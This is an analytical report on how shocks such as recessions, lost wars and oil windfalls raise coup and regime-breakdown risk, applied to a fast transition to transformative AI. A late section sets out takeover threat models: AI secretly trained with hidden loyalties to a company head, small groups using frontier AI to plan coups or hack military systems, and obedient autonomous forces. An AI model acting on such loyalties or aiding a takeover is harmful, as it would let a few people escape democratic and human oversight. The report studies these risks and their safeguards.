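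Chance is a plausible explanation for a cluster of coup attempts only if the normal rate was high enough. If attempts occur independently at an average of two a year, the probability that a 16-year record includes nine within any 12-month period is only about 2%. At three a year, it is about 22%.

Good Authority's *Are coups really contagious* suggests that plotters may also have learned from the successful coups of 2021 that foreign governments would do little to punish a coup. In the earlier example of an officer weighing a coup, halving the expected punishment would lower the chance of success the officer needs from 33% to 20%.

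### The protests and coups of 2024 to 2026

Young people led protests in many countries in 2024 and 2025, and a cluster of coups and attempted coups followed in Africa.

| Date | Country | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 25 June 2024 | Kenya | Protesters against new taxes storm parliament; the president withdraws the taxes and stays in office |
| 5 August 2024 | Bangladesh | Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina flees after weeks of student-led protests |
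| Late August 2025 | Indonesia | Protests over lawmakers' allowances spread; the president stays |
| 9 September 2025 | Nepal | Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigns the day after police shoot protesters |
| 25 September 2025 | Madagascar | Protests over water and power cuts begin |
| 27 September 2025 | Morocco | Protests over health care and schools begin; the king and government stay |
| 14 October 2025 | Madagascar | An army unit that had joined the protesters takes power |
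| 26 November 2025 | Guinea-Bissau | Officers seize power just before the announcement of election results |
| 7 December 2025 | Benin | A coup attempt fails |
| August 2026 | Niger | Powell and Thyne provisionally record another attempt |

Protesters clearly copied symbols. The pirate flag from the Japanese comic *One Piece* appeared in Indonesia, then Nepal, and later Madagascar and Morocco. Madagascar's protests began only 16 days after Nepal's prime minister resigned, but Nepal's came 13 months after Hasina's fall in nearby Bangladesh, which is hard to reconcile with rapid copying. Each country also had its own grievance, such as job quotas in Bangladesh and the social media ban in Nepal.

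This sequence does not establish contagion, because a list of protests leaves out the countries where young people watched the same videos and stayed at home. A proper test would compare countries with similar incomes, prices and youth unemployment, and check whether those with closer ties to Nepal had more protests after 9 September than before. Even if protest spread, that would not show that regime breakdown did too. The governments of Kenya, Indonesia and Morocco survived, and Nepal's president appointed an interim prime minister and called an election.

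In Madagascar the army decided the outcome. CAPSAT, the unit that took power, had also helped the ousted president, Andry Rajoelina, take power in 2009. Madagascar therefore fits Singh's description of a country already prone to coups. The case also shows how coups could spread indirectly, if protests spread and give officers an opportunity.

The three coups and attempts of late 2025 fell within 54 days, but this is weak evidence of contagion. Even if attempts occurred independently, at an average of two a year, there would be about a 60% chance of such a cluster in 16 years.

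### Why 50 breakdowns may count as only a few

Whether countries copy one another or suffer the same shock, their fates are not independent, so a wave provides less evidence than the number of countries suggests. A standard formula gives the number of independent cases that would carry the same information as n countries hit by one shock:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of the countries. It is 0 if their outcomes are unrelated and 1 if all the regimes survive or fall together. Suppose one shock hits 100 countries and 50 of their regimes break down.

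| ρ | Equivalent independent cases | Approximate 95% interval for the risk in a similar shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 0.05 | 17 | 26% to 74% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 5% to 95% |
| 0.5 | 2 | Almost any value |

If ρ is 0.2, the 50 breakdowns carry about as much information as two or three independent ones. Many studies adjust their margins of error for repeated observations of the same country, but this does not correct for different countries being hit in the same year.

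Dependence also makes years with many breakdowns more likely without changing the average. Suppose there are 150 regimes, each with a 2% yearly risk of breakdown. On average three break down each year, and if they are independent, ten or more break down in the same year only about once in a thousand years. Now suppose the risk is 11% in one year out of ten, when a common shock strikes, and 1% in the others. The average is still three a year, but about 16 regimes break down in a shock year.

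## Why different methods give different sizes

Estimates of the same effect can differ more than tenfold. For example, Kim's estimates of how much slow growth adds to the risk of a coup attempt differ by that much with and without weather as an instrument. Some gaps come from bias in the estimates, and others arise because the methods measure effects in different countries.

### Leaders choose when to fight

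Leaders' choices about when to fight can distort the estimates in either direction. War will look safer for leaders than it is if secure leaders start most wars, and more dangerous than it is if endangered leaders start wars as a gamble, because some of them would have fallen anyway.

Suppose one leader in ten is insecure, with a 20% yearly risk of removal, and the rest have a 2% risk. If half of the leaders who start wars are insecure, 11% of those who start wars will be removed within a year even if war has no effect on their risk, compared with about 4% of all leaders.

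Chiozza and Goemans deal with this by modelling the start of conflicts and the loss of office together. They first estimate each leader's risk of starting a conflict, leaving office by regular means and being forcibly removed. They then use the estimated risks of losing office to explain conflict, and the estimated risk of starting a conflict to explain loss of office. Separating these two effects requires variables that directly affect only one of the outcomes. They assume, for example, that a country's number of borders and level of military mobilization affect the decision to fight but not the leader's hold on power. The assumption about mobilization is doubtful, since a large army can also carry out a coup.

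In this model, leaders likely to lose office by regular means start fewer conflicts, while those at risk of forcible removal start more. *Peace through Insecurity*, an earlier paper by Chiozza and Goemans on leaders from 1919 to 1992, did not separate the two risks and found that insecure leaders started fewer crises. If the later result is right, some leaders who started and lost wars were already at risk of forcible removal, so simple comparisons exaggerate the effect of defeat.

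Defeat is still associated with forcible removal in the joint model, but the estimate is very imprecise. The coefficient is between 0.74 and 0.93, depending on how the model fills in missing economic data. It comes from a probit, a relative of the logit, so it can be compared with the earlier multipliers only after both are converted into yearly risks. The table converts them for a leader with the average risk of 4.4%, assuming that the higher hazard lasts all year.

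| Model | Yearly risk after defeat | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|
| Summary model (hazard multiplied by 18) | 56% | 13 |
| Model with more adjustments (hazard multiplied by 8) | 30% | 7 |
| Joint model | 17% to 22% | 4 to 5 |

The 95% intervals in the joint model include both no effect and a roughly ninefold increase. With only 49 defeated leaders in the data, this result is weak evidence against an effect. The raw counts and both simpler models link defeat to greater danger for leaders, so defeat very probably endangers them, but perhaps by less than the best-known multipliers suggest.

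The joint model also supports the idea that fighting can temporarily protect a leader. The yearly risk of forcible removal falls from 4.4% to about 2% during a conflict that the leader started. In one of the five versions of the data, the interval for this effect just includes zero.

### Coups also cause recessions

Political trouble can damage the economy both before a coup, when investors hold back, and after it. In the International Monetary Fund working paper *Political Fragility*, Aya and Tucker (2026) compared 251 country-years with coup attempts between 1970 and 2023 with coup-free country-years. They gave more weight to coup-free country-years that resembled the coup cases in life expectancy, trade, population growth, resource income and number of recent coups. Growth was 2.3 percentage points lower in the year of a coup, and total growth over the following five years was about 5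 points lower. Using data on 180 countries, Blum and Gründler (2020) similarly found in *Political Stability and Economic Prosperity* that instability lowers growth by 2 to 3 points.

Among countries that had coups, growth averaged just over 1% in coup years and 4.0% in years well away from a coup, a difference of nearly 3 points. If the coup itself lowers growth by 2.3 points, that effect would account for most of the difference, and recessions that lead to coups would explain little of it.

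Coups can themselves lower growth, and this reverse causation makes recessions look more dangerous than they are. Most studies therefore use growth in the year before the coup, which averaged 2.7%, or 1.3 points below normal. This removes only part of the error, because even that gap may partly reflect fear of the coming coup or damage from an earlier one. In sub-Saharan Africa, 36 of the 148 country-years with a coup had another coup in the year before or after.

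Aya and Tucker estimate the economic damage from coups with a weighting method that cannot adjust for a sudden event, such as a collapse in export prices, that both slows growth and provokes officers to attempt a coup. Blum and Gründler's estimate relies on coups being hard to anticipate, but growth was already weak the year before a coup. According to Aya and Tucker, Blum and Gründler also use coups in neighbouring countries as an instrument. The instrument works only if coups spread across borders, and Miller and colleagues found little evidence that they do.

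### Why the weather studies find larger effects

Using weather as an instrument should remove the exaggeration from reverse causation and give smaller estimates. Kim's are at least 15 times larger. One reason is that errors in income data shrink ordinary estimates. If the errors are random, the relationship is

estimated effect = true effect × V/(V + E)

where V is the variance of true growth (the square of its standard deviation) and E is the variance of the errors. Suppose each point of lost growth really adds 0.5 points to the risk of a coup attempt. If true growth and the errors both have a standard deviation of 4 points, V and E are both 16, and the study will find an effect of only 0.25. Many of the years it treats as recessions were normal years with bad data.

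Country controls can make this worse, because they remove real, lasting differences in growth between countries but leave the errors in the yearly figures. If V falls to 8, the estimated effect drops to 0.17. Using rainfall avoids the problem as long as rainfall is unrelated to those errors.

The correlations between Kim's four income sources indicate how large the errors are. If two sources have independent errors of equal size, the correlation between their growth rates is V/(V + E). The actual correlations of 0.49 to 0.78 imply that errors shrink ordinary estimates by about a fifth to a half, so correcting for them would at most double the estimates. The sources may also share errors from the same national statistics, which would not lower the correlation, so the correction could be larger. But to explain a factor of 15, the errors would have to be far larger than the correlations suggest.

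Another reason is that weather studies measure the effect only where weather changes income, mostly in farming economies. Suppose each lost point of income adds 1.4 points to coup risk in a fifth of countries, all dependent on farming, and nothing elsewhere. A weather study would find 1.4, while an ordinary comparison of all countries would find about 0.28. If data errors halve the second figure, it becomes 0.14, close to the top of Kim's ordinary range. Both results could then be roughly right, but only the smaller one, corrected for data errors, would apply to an average country.

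Weak instruments are a more serious problem, because they magnify the error from both chance and any direct effect of rain on politics. If dry weather directly helps plotters or protesters, it pushes the estimate up. Without better instruments, nobody can tell how much of Kim's large estimate is due to this direct effect.

### Three million models of coups

Researchers also reach different results because they control for different variables. Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt (2016), in *When to Expect a Coup D'État?*, reviewed 42 studies of coups and found that even the most common variable, income per head, appeared in fewer than 80% of them. They then tested 66 proposed causes with extreme bounds analysis, the method that Miller and colleagues applied to contagion.

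The data cover coup attempts in 164 countries, month by month, from 1952 to 2011. Every model included seven common variables, such as growth, income and democracy, plus the variable under test and up to three others. Using every possible combination of those others produced more than three million models. A cause counted as robust if, averaged over all the models, its estimated effect had more than a 90% probability of lying on one side of zero.

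| When the cause survived | What made coup attempts more likely |
|---|---|
| With region controls and with country controls | Slow economic growth, government crises, purges, repression, perceived instability, insecure property rights, few democracies in the region, slow population growth |
| With region controls only | An earlier coup, especially a recent one; general strikes |
| With country controls only | Civil war, riots, a small population, a longer-lasting regime |

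Income per head, democracy and the size and structure of the armed forces all failed the test. A cause that failed may still be important, because the test is strict and some of the data are poor. Having had an earlier coup failed the test with country controls, probably because it varies little over time within one country.

Survival models don't establish causation. Purges and government crises may be early stages of the same power struggle that ends in a coup. Controlling for such events can also make the estimated effect of a recession too small. If a recession causes riots that lead to a coup, a model that holds riots constant leaves out that part of the effect.

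Growth was a statistically significant predictor in 79% of the models with region controls and 69% of those with country controls. On average, ten percentage points less growth raised the yearly risk of a coup attempt by about 1.5 to 1.8 percentage points from a normal rate of about 5%, a relative risk of 1.3 to 1.4. Chiozza and Goemans's joint model gives almost the same relative risk for forcible removal. This agreement suggests that the choice of control variables isn't the main reason ordinary and weather-based estimates differ.

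### Results that go unpublished

Gassebner and colleagues point out that without a standard model, researchers have a reason to choose the model that best supports their theory. Journals can add to the problem if they prefer statistically significant results. Both kinds of selection make published effects too large, especially when the estimates are imprecise.

Suppose the true effect is 0.5 and each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.7. An estimate must exceed about 1.4 to be significant, so only about one study in nine will find a significant positive effect. If journals publish only those studies, the average published effect will be about 1.7, more than three times the true one.

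The weather studies look vulnerable to publication bias. The confidence intervals around the main estimates of Miguel and colleagues and of Burke and Leigh barely exclude zero, as one would expect if less striking results had gone unpublished. But studies of rare events often produce such intervals even when no results have been withheld.

Krishnarajan's list of studies is split almost evenly, so selection has not hidden every negative result. But single findings can be fragile. Only one earlier study in Gassebner and colleagues' review had tested population growth, and it found that faster growth led to more coups in Africa. In their own models, faster growth is associated with fewer coups.

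### The best available ranges

The table's ranges allow for these problems where the evidence permits. For coup attempts after a recession, the lower end comes from Gassebner and colleagues. The upper end is double the 47% increase for autocracies in *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters*, to allow for errors in the income data. For defeat in war, the range covers all three models. The true uncertainty is wider than most of these ranges, partly because countries hit by the same shock do not provide independent evidence.

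| Shock | Relative risk | Outcome | Population studied | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat in war | 4 to 13 | Irregular removal within a year | Leaders worldwide, 1919–2003 | High that the risk rises, low for the size |
| War, averaged over all outcomes | About 3.4 | Leader's exile, jailing or death within a year of the war's end | Leaders worldwide, 1919–2003 | Low to moderate, because the figure is unadjusted |
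| Civil war | About 1.8 | Irregular removal | Leaders worldwide, 1919–2003 | Low; there may be no effect |
| Growth ten points lower | 1.1 to 1.6 | Regime breakdown the next year | Regimes of all kinds, 1789–2014 | Moderate |
| Recession, or growth ten points lower | 1.3 to 1.9 | Coup attempt | Countries worldwide; autocracies for the upper end | Moderate |
| Growth 6 to 8 points lower because of weather | About 3 | Coup attempt | Countries where weather strongly affects income | Moderate that the risk rises, low for the size |
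| State of emergency | 1.6 to 1.8 | Decline in democracy | 60 democracies, 1974–2016 | Moderate as a warning sign, low as a cause |
| Currency crash | 1.3 to 1.6 | National leader leaves office by any route | 103 countries, 1971–2003 | Moderate, but most exits seem to be legal |
| Default | About 1.4 | National leader leaves office by any route | Democracies, 1980–2003 | Low |
| Giant oil or gas discovery | 0.5 to 0.7 | Leader's fall to a domestic coup | Autocrats, with discoveries from 1868 to 2011 | Moderate |
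| Better weapons than the median | About 0.5 | Democratization | Autocracies, 1820–2010 | Low to moderate |
| Half of neighbours newly democratic | 0.5 to 1.4 | Breakdown of an autocracy | 125 autocracies, 1875–2004 | Low |
| Epidemic, food-price rise, new communication technology or labour-saving machines | No usable estimate | Coup or regime breakdown | None | None |

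## Which past shocks resemble a fast transition to transformative AI

None of the relative risks estimated so far comes from a shock like the arrival of transformative AI. Anyone who wants to estimate the relative risk for AI therefore has to decide which past shocks it resembles, and in what respects.

### Seven features to compare

Speed matters because a fast change leaves people and governments less time to adapt. The effect on total income and who receives the gains also matter, since recessions and windfalls have had opposite effects on some rulers. A permanent change gives plotters and protesters less reason to hurry than a brief one. Rulers who need their people's work, taxes and military service have to offer something in return, so a shock that reduces this need weakens the public's bargaining position. Regimes are more likely to break down around the same time if a shock hits every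 country at once. A rival's threat of war can push a government into rash decisions, and a war may end in defeat.

The table compares past shocks with a scenario in which AI takes over most paid work within a few years. In this scenario, total income rises, and most of the gain goes to the owners of AI and to governments that can tax or control it. The change is permanent, governments need fewer workers and soldiers, most countries are affected at about the same time, and rival powers fear falling behind. A close match scores 1, a partial match ½ and a mismatch 0.

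| Shock | Speed | Total income | Who gains | Permanence | Need for people | Reach | Threat of war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession or financial crisis | 1, a year or two | 0, falls | 0, most people lose | 0, usually reverses | 0, no change | ½, sometimes worldwide | 0, rare | 1½ |
| Drought or food-price rise | 1, months | 0, falls in poor countries | 0, few people | 0, usually reverses | 0, no change | ½, a region or all food importers | 0, rare | 1½ |
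| Epidemic | 1, months | 0, falls | 0, few people | 0, passes | 0, no change | 1, often worldwide | 0, rare | 2 |
| Lost war | 1, months or years | 0, falls | 0, the enemy | ½, lost land may not return | 0, rises | 0, a few countries | 1, already at war | 2½ |
| Labour-saving machines | 0, decades | 1, rises | 1, owners | 1, lasting | ½, fewer workers only | 0, one country after another | 0, rare | 3½ |
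| Radio, phones and internet | ½, about a decade | 1, rises slowly | 0, most users | 1, lasting | 0, no change | 1, most countries | 0, rare | 3½ |
| Modern weapons | ½, decades, but faster for importers | 0, little change | ½, the state gains power, not income | 1, lasting | ½, fewer soldiers only | ½, great powers first | 1, rivals arm | 4 |
| Oil windfall | 1, months or years | 1, rises | 1, the state and owners | ½, decades | ½, less tax from workers, as many soldiers | ½, one country or all exporters | 0, rare | 4½ |

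These scores are judgements, and a reader who gave more weight to the threat of war could rank weapons above oil. The scores also don't measure the size of the danger. A lost war resembles the AI scenario less than machines do, but it has the largest known effect on leaders.

No past shock scores 1 for the need for people, because no government has yet been able to do without taxpayers, workers and soldiers all at once. Oil makes a ruler less dependent on taxpayers, machines replace some workers, and modern weapons replace some soldiers.

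### The American economy in late 2026

The United States currently looks more like a country with a windfall than one in recession. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, nearly twice the rate of the second. The government raised the figure from an initial 3.4%, partly because businesses had invested more in AI and software.

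Between July and September, only 49.6% of gross domestic income went to employees, counting benefits as well as wages (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Hourly wages rose 3% over the year to November while prices rose 3.7% (Rainey, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, 2026), so an average hour of work bought slightly less than a year earlier.

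The jobs figures are harder to interpret. Sellers (2026), in *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, describes hiring as stalled, yet unemployment fell to 4.0%. Rainey reports that the workforce shrank by a million over the year, so unemployment may be low partly because people have given up looking for work. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*, mentions another explanation, that fewer immigrants are arriving, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. Under either explanation, the national figures do not yet show AI replacing workers on a large scale.

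AI is also not clearly responsible for the fall in labour's share. By a different official measure, the share dropped from 63.9% in early 2000 to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). Most of that decline came before the current AI boom. In June, the New York Fed's *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) put the fall since the pandemic at only 1.6 percentage points and found that it resembled earlier economic cycles. *The False Panic Over Workers’ Declining Share of Income* (Long, 2026) rejects the alarm altogether. However, the share fell by 0.9 points between the first and second quarters of 2026, too late for the New York Fed to include. One quarter is too short to establish a trend, but a few more like it would be hard to explain as an ordinary cycle.

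The political effect of the gap between profits and pay may not depend on what caused it. Ma (2026) reports in *The record gap between corporate profits and worker pay* that Diane Swonk, chief economist at the accounting firm KPMG, sees an "undercurrent of betrayal" in the gap.

### Whether AI is a windfall

A fast transition to transformative AI would resemble an oil windfall more than a recession because total income would rise. But oil money goes straight to the government, whereas profits from AI go to companies and their shareholders. The American government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on individuals' incomes and payrolls.

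Some of the spending on AI also leaves the country. Net imports of large computers reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023, according to Fortune (2026). Buying a server abroad raises investment and imports by the same amount, so it adds nothing to GDP until someone uses the server. For now, AI is a windfall mainly for investors and suppliers.

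The comparison with oil will fit better if governments come to get most of their revenue from AI companies. Suppose a government has revenue of 100, of which 80 comes from taxing people's work. A general strike that stops half of all work costs it 40% of its revenue. If AI companies later pay 160 in tax and workers pay 40, the same strike costs only 20 out of 200, or 10%, and the government can afford to wait it out.

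The choice of comparison matters most for autocracies. Treating AI as a recession implies that autocrats will be easier to overthrow, whereas treating it as a windfall implies that they will last longer. For established democracies, the oil studies suggest little change. This is weak reassurance, because oil-rich democracies such as Norway still needed human soldiers and workers.

The period before the money arrives may also be dangerous, as Langø and colleagues argued for oil discoveries. People who expect AI to make control of the state far more valuable have a reason to seize power early, though nobody has tested this for AI.

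### What a crash or a war would change

If investors lost faith in AI and stopped funding data centres, the United States would have a recession and possibly a financial crisis. In rich democracies, past financial crises have more often led to far-right gains and divided parliaments than to regime breakdown. But firms that automated jobs during the slump might not bring them back in the recovery. Workers would then have a brief reason to revolt, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, but would lose bargaining power permanently.

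Labour's share of income could help show whether a slump during an AI transition differed from earlier ones. The New York Fed found that the share rose during most recessions before 2000 and again at the start of the pandemic. If it fell during an AI slump, automation would be one likely reason.

If there were a war, the figures for lost wars would be relevant only to a defeated country. But *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that a war, or the threat of one, could also lead armed forces to adopt autonomous weapons without adequate safeguards. A government may accept a higher risk of a coup to avoid defeat. If this argument is right, even the winner of a war fought with AI might end up with an army that one person could turn against the state.

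A government could respond to either crisis with emergency powers. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and urged Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence (Giella 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The speech had no legal force, because only the president can declare a national emergency. Sanders's bill has been stuck in committee since September, but he plans to reintroduce it in January, when Democrats take control of both chambers (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*).

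Sanders was asking for a law, which Congress would debate and could later amend. A presidential declaration would instead give more power to the executive, and democracies have declined 1.6 to 1.8 times as often during emergencies as at other times. Forethought also warns that a head of state could use emergency powers to put AI systems into government quickly and with little oversight. This could happen even if the president declared the emergency to control AI.

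### How a small group could take power

Mature democracies rarely have coups, according to Forethought, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too. AI that outperforms the best human experts, and robots that can replace soldiers, could remove this protection. A president could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only the president. The head of an AI company could secretly train a system to serve him, and that system could build the same loyalty into its successors. Or a few executives and officials could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack military systems or design weapons.

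A hypothetical example shows why replacing people with AI systems could make a coup more likely to succeed. Suppose a coup needs five commanders to obey an illegal order, and each independently has a 30% chance of obeying. The chance that all five obey is 0.3^5, or about 0.2%. Now suppose AI systems replace the five commanders' units and all follow the same rules. If there is a 30% chance that those rules let a president override the law, the coup's chance of success is also 30%. If the systems come from two suppliers, and each supplier's rules independently have a 30% chance of allowing the override, the coup's chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%.

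The example exaggerates the contrast, because human commanders watch one another and often switch sides together. It also leaves out the possibility that AI systems refuse illegal orders more reliably than people do, in which case automation would make coups harder. Forethought accepts that there will be pressure to build systems that obey the law. It recommends that militaries buy from several suppliers, that nobody control enough systems to stage a coup alone, and that outside experts check systems for hidden loyalties. It argues that such measures could make the risk very low.

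Existing coup data would leave out some AI-enabled takeovers. The podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025) distinguishes coups by companies from those by heads of state. Powell and Thyne count only attempts by soldiers or other members of the state, so under their definition a company's successful seizure of power would be a regime breakdown but not a coup. There is no base rate for takeovers by companies.

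Others expect people to lose power without any takeover. *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, extends the argument about oil to AI. Governments and companies now invest in people's education and health partly because they need productive workers. Drago and Laine argue that this incentive disappears once AI does the work, much as it does for a ruler whose revenue comes from oil.

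*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and coauthors, argues more broadly that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people to function. As AI takes over more roles, each could drift away from what people want, and changes in one would speed up changes in the others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Hadshar stressed both gradual change and deliberate power grabs in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025.

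If Kulveit and his coauthors are right, a country could keep its elections and constitution while its voters lost most of their influence. The Historical Regimes Data would record no breakdown, and V-Dem's scores might fall only slightly. A low estimate of the risk of regime breakdown is therefore not evidence against their argument.

### Why institutions might hold

Sceptics can point to how well rich democracies have survived earlier shocks. The political scientist Daniel Treisman wrote for Good Authority that no democracy has failed with an income per head above $22,000 or after lasting 65 years. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023) puts the probability of breakdown in the United States as extremely low. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021), adds that it is far lower than in any democracy that has failed. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022)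 similarly argues that economic and institutional strengths help explain why backsliding democracies have survived more often than they have broken down.

Treisman's model uses income, growth, a country's democratic history and its neighbours. It would probably imply that an AI boom is good for democracy, because the country would be richer. That conclusion would be wrong if income protects democracy by giving many people economic power that AI then takes away. All the evidence on rich democracies comes from countries that depended on their citizens' work.

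Rau and Stokes (2024), in *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century*, examined whether inequality plays a central role in recent democratic erosion. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article from the American Federation of Teachers, reports that inequality consistently predicted erosion across more than 100 statistical models. A democracy's age gave it little protection from erosion, although older democracies had been almost immune to coups in the twentieth century. The link between inequality and erosion matters for AI because a falling labour share usually increases inequality, as richer people own most of the capital.

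The V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* finds that American democracy has already fallen to its 1965 level and describes a rapid concentration of power in the presidency. These findings do not contradict Treisman, since a country can become much less democratic without its regime breaking down. Stanford's *The Global Democratic Decline Revisited*, which summarizes Treisman's work, describes a breakdown of American democracy as very unlikely but erosion as plausible.

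Another objection is that the transition will not be fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to reorganize around a new technology. On that view, the introduction of machines is a better comparison than windfalls or wars, and governments will have time to respond. Low unemployment is consistent with this view, but also with the early stage of a fast transition.

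American voters have so far expressed their discontent through elections. Giella reports that 70% of Americans oppose new AI data centres in their area, and that voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict them in the November 2026 midterms. The governing party also lost both chambers of Congress. This is some evidence that existing institutions can absorb conflict over AI, though only while job losses remain limited.

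Autocracies may be at risk earlier than democracies. *AI-amplified democratic backsliding*, an index of 27 countries, rates a given level of AI capability as more dangerous in an autocracy than in a democracy. This is an assumption built into the index, so the scores cannot test whether it is true. But it fits the studies of oil and weapons, in which the main effect was to keep existing autocracies in place.

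### A worked estimate

Suppose an established rich democracy has a 0.1% yearly hazard of regime breakdown. This figure is an assumption, because there are no breakdowns of such countries to estimate it from. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US*, a blog post responding to Treisman, counts 1,076 country-years in democracies more than 50 years old and finds no backsliding by its measure. That record is consistent with a yearly hazard of up to about 0.34%, or perhaps more.

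The table applies multipliers of 1.2, 1.5 and 9 for five years. The first two are close to the long-run and post-1945 estimates, respectively, for growth ten percentage points lower. The third is the unadjusted ratio for exile, jail or death after a lost war.

| Multiplier | Five-year risk if the normal hazard is 0.1% | Five-year risk if it is 0.34% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shock) | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 1.2 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
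| 1.5 | 0.75% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 4.4% | 14.4% |

None of these multipliers transfers directly to AI. The two smaller ones are for falling income, but AI is more likely to raise income. The largest is for leaders rather than regimes. Many of those leaders' regimes survived, and some of the leaders lost power to an invading army. This multiplier also applied for only about a year. If an annual hazard of 0.1% is nine times as high for one year and normal for the next four, the five-year risk is 1.3%, compared with 4.4% if the hazard stays that high for all five years.

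The risk also depends on which outcome is considered, because substantial democratic decline is far more common than breakdown. At the 3% yearly rate assumed earlier for democracies in general, the risk of decline over five years is 14%. An emergency lasting all five years would raise it to 24% if emergencies increase the yearly risk by 75%, as estimated. Rich democracies may do better than average, but their age alone gives them little protection.

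The most important assumption is that the protections behind the 0.1% hazard survive. Multiplying a low hazard takes for granted that soldiers can still refuse illegal orders, officials can still resign or leak, and the government still needs its taxpayers. AI could remove these protections instead of just putting them under strain. Suppose there is a probability p that it does so at the start of the five years, and that the hazard then rises to 5% a year, the upper end of the normal range before the First World War. The five-year risk is

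p × 22.6% + (1 − p) × 0.5%

With p at 1%, the total is 0.7%, about the same as with a multiplier of 1.5. With p at 5%, it is 1.6%, and with p at 20%, it is 4.9%, which is higher than the total from a ninefold hazard lasting all five years. The estimate therefore depends more on p than on which past shock is used to set the multiplier, and p cannot be estimated from past shocks.
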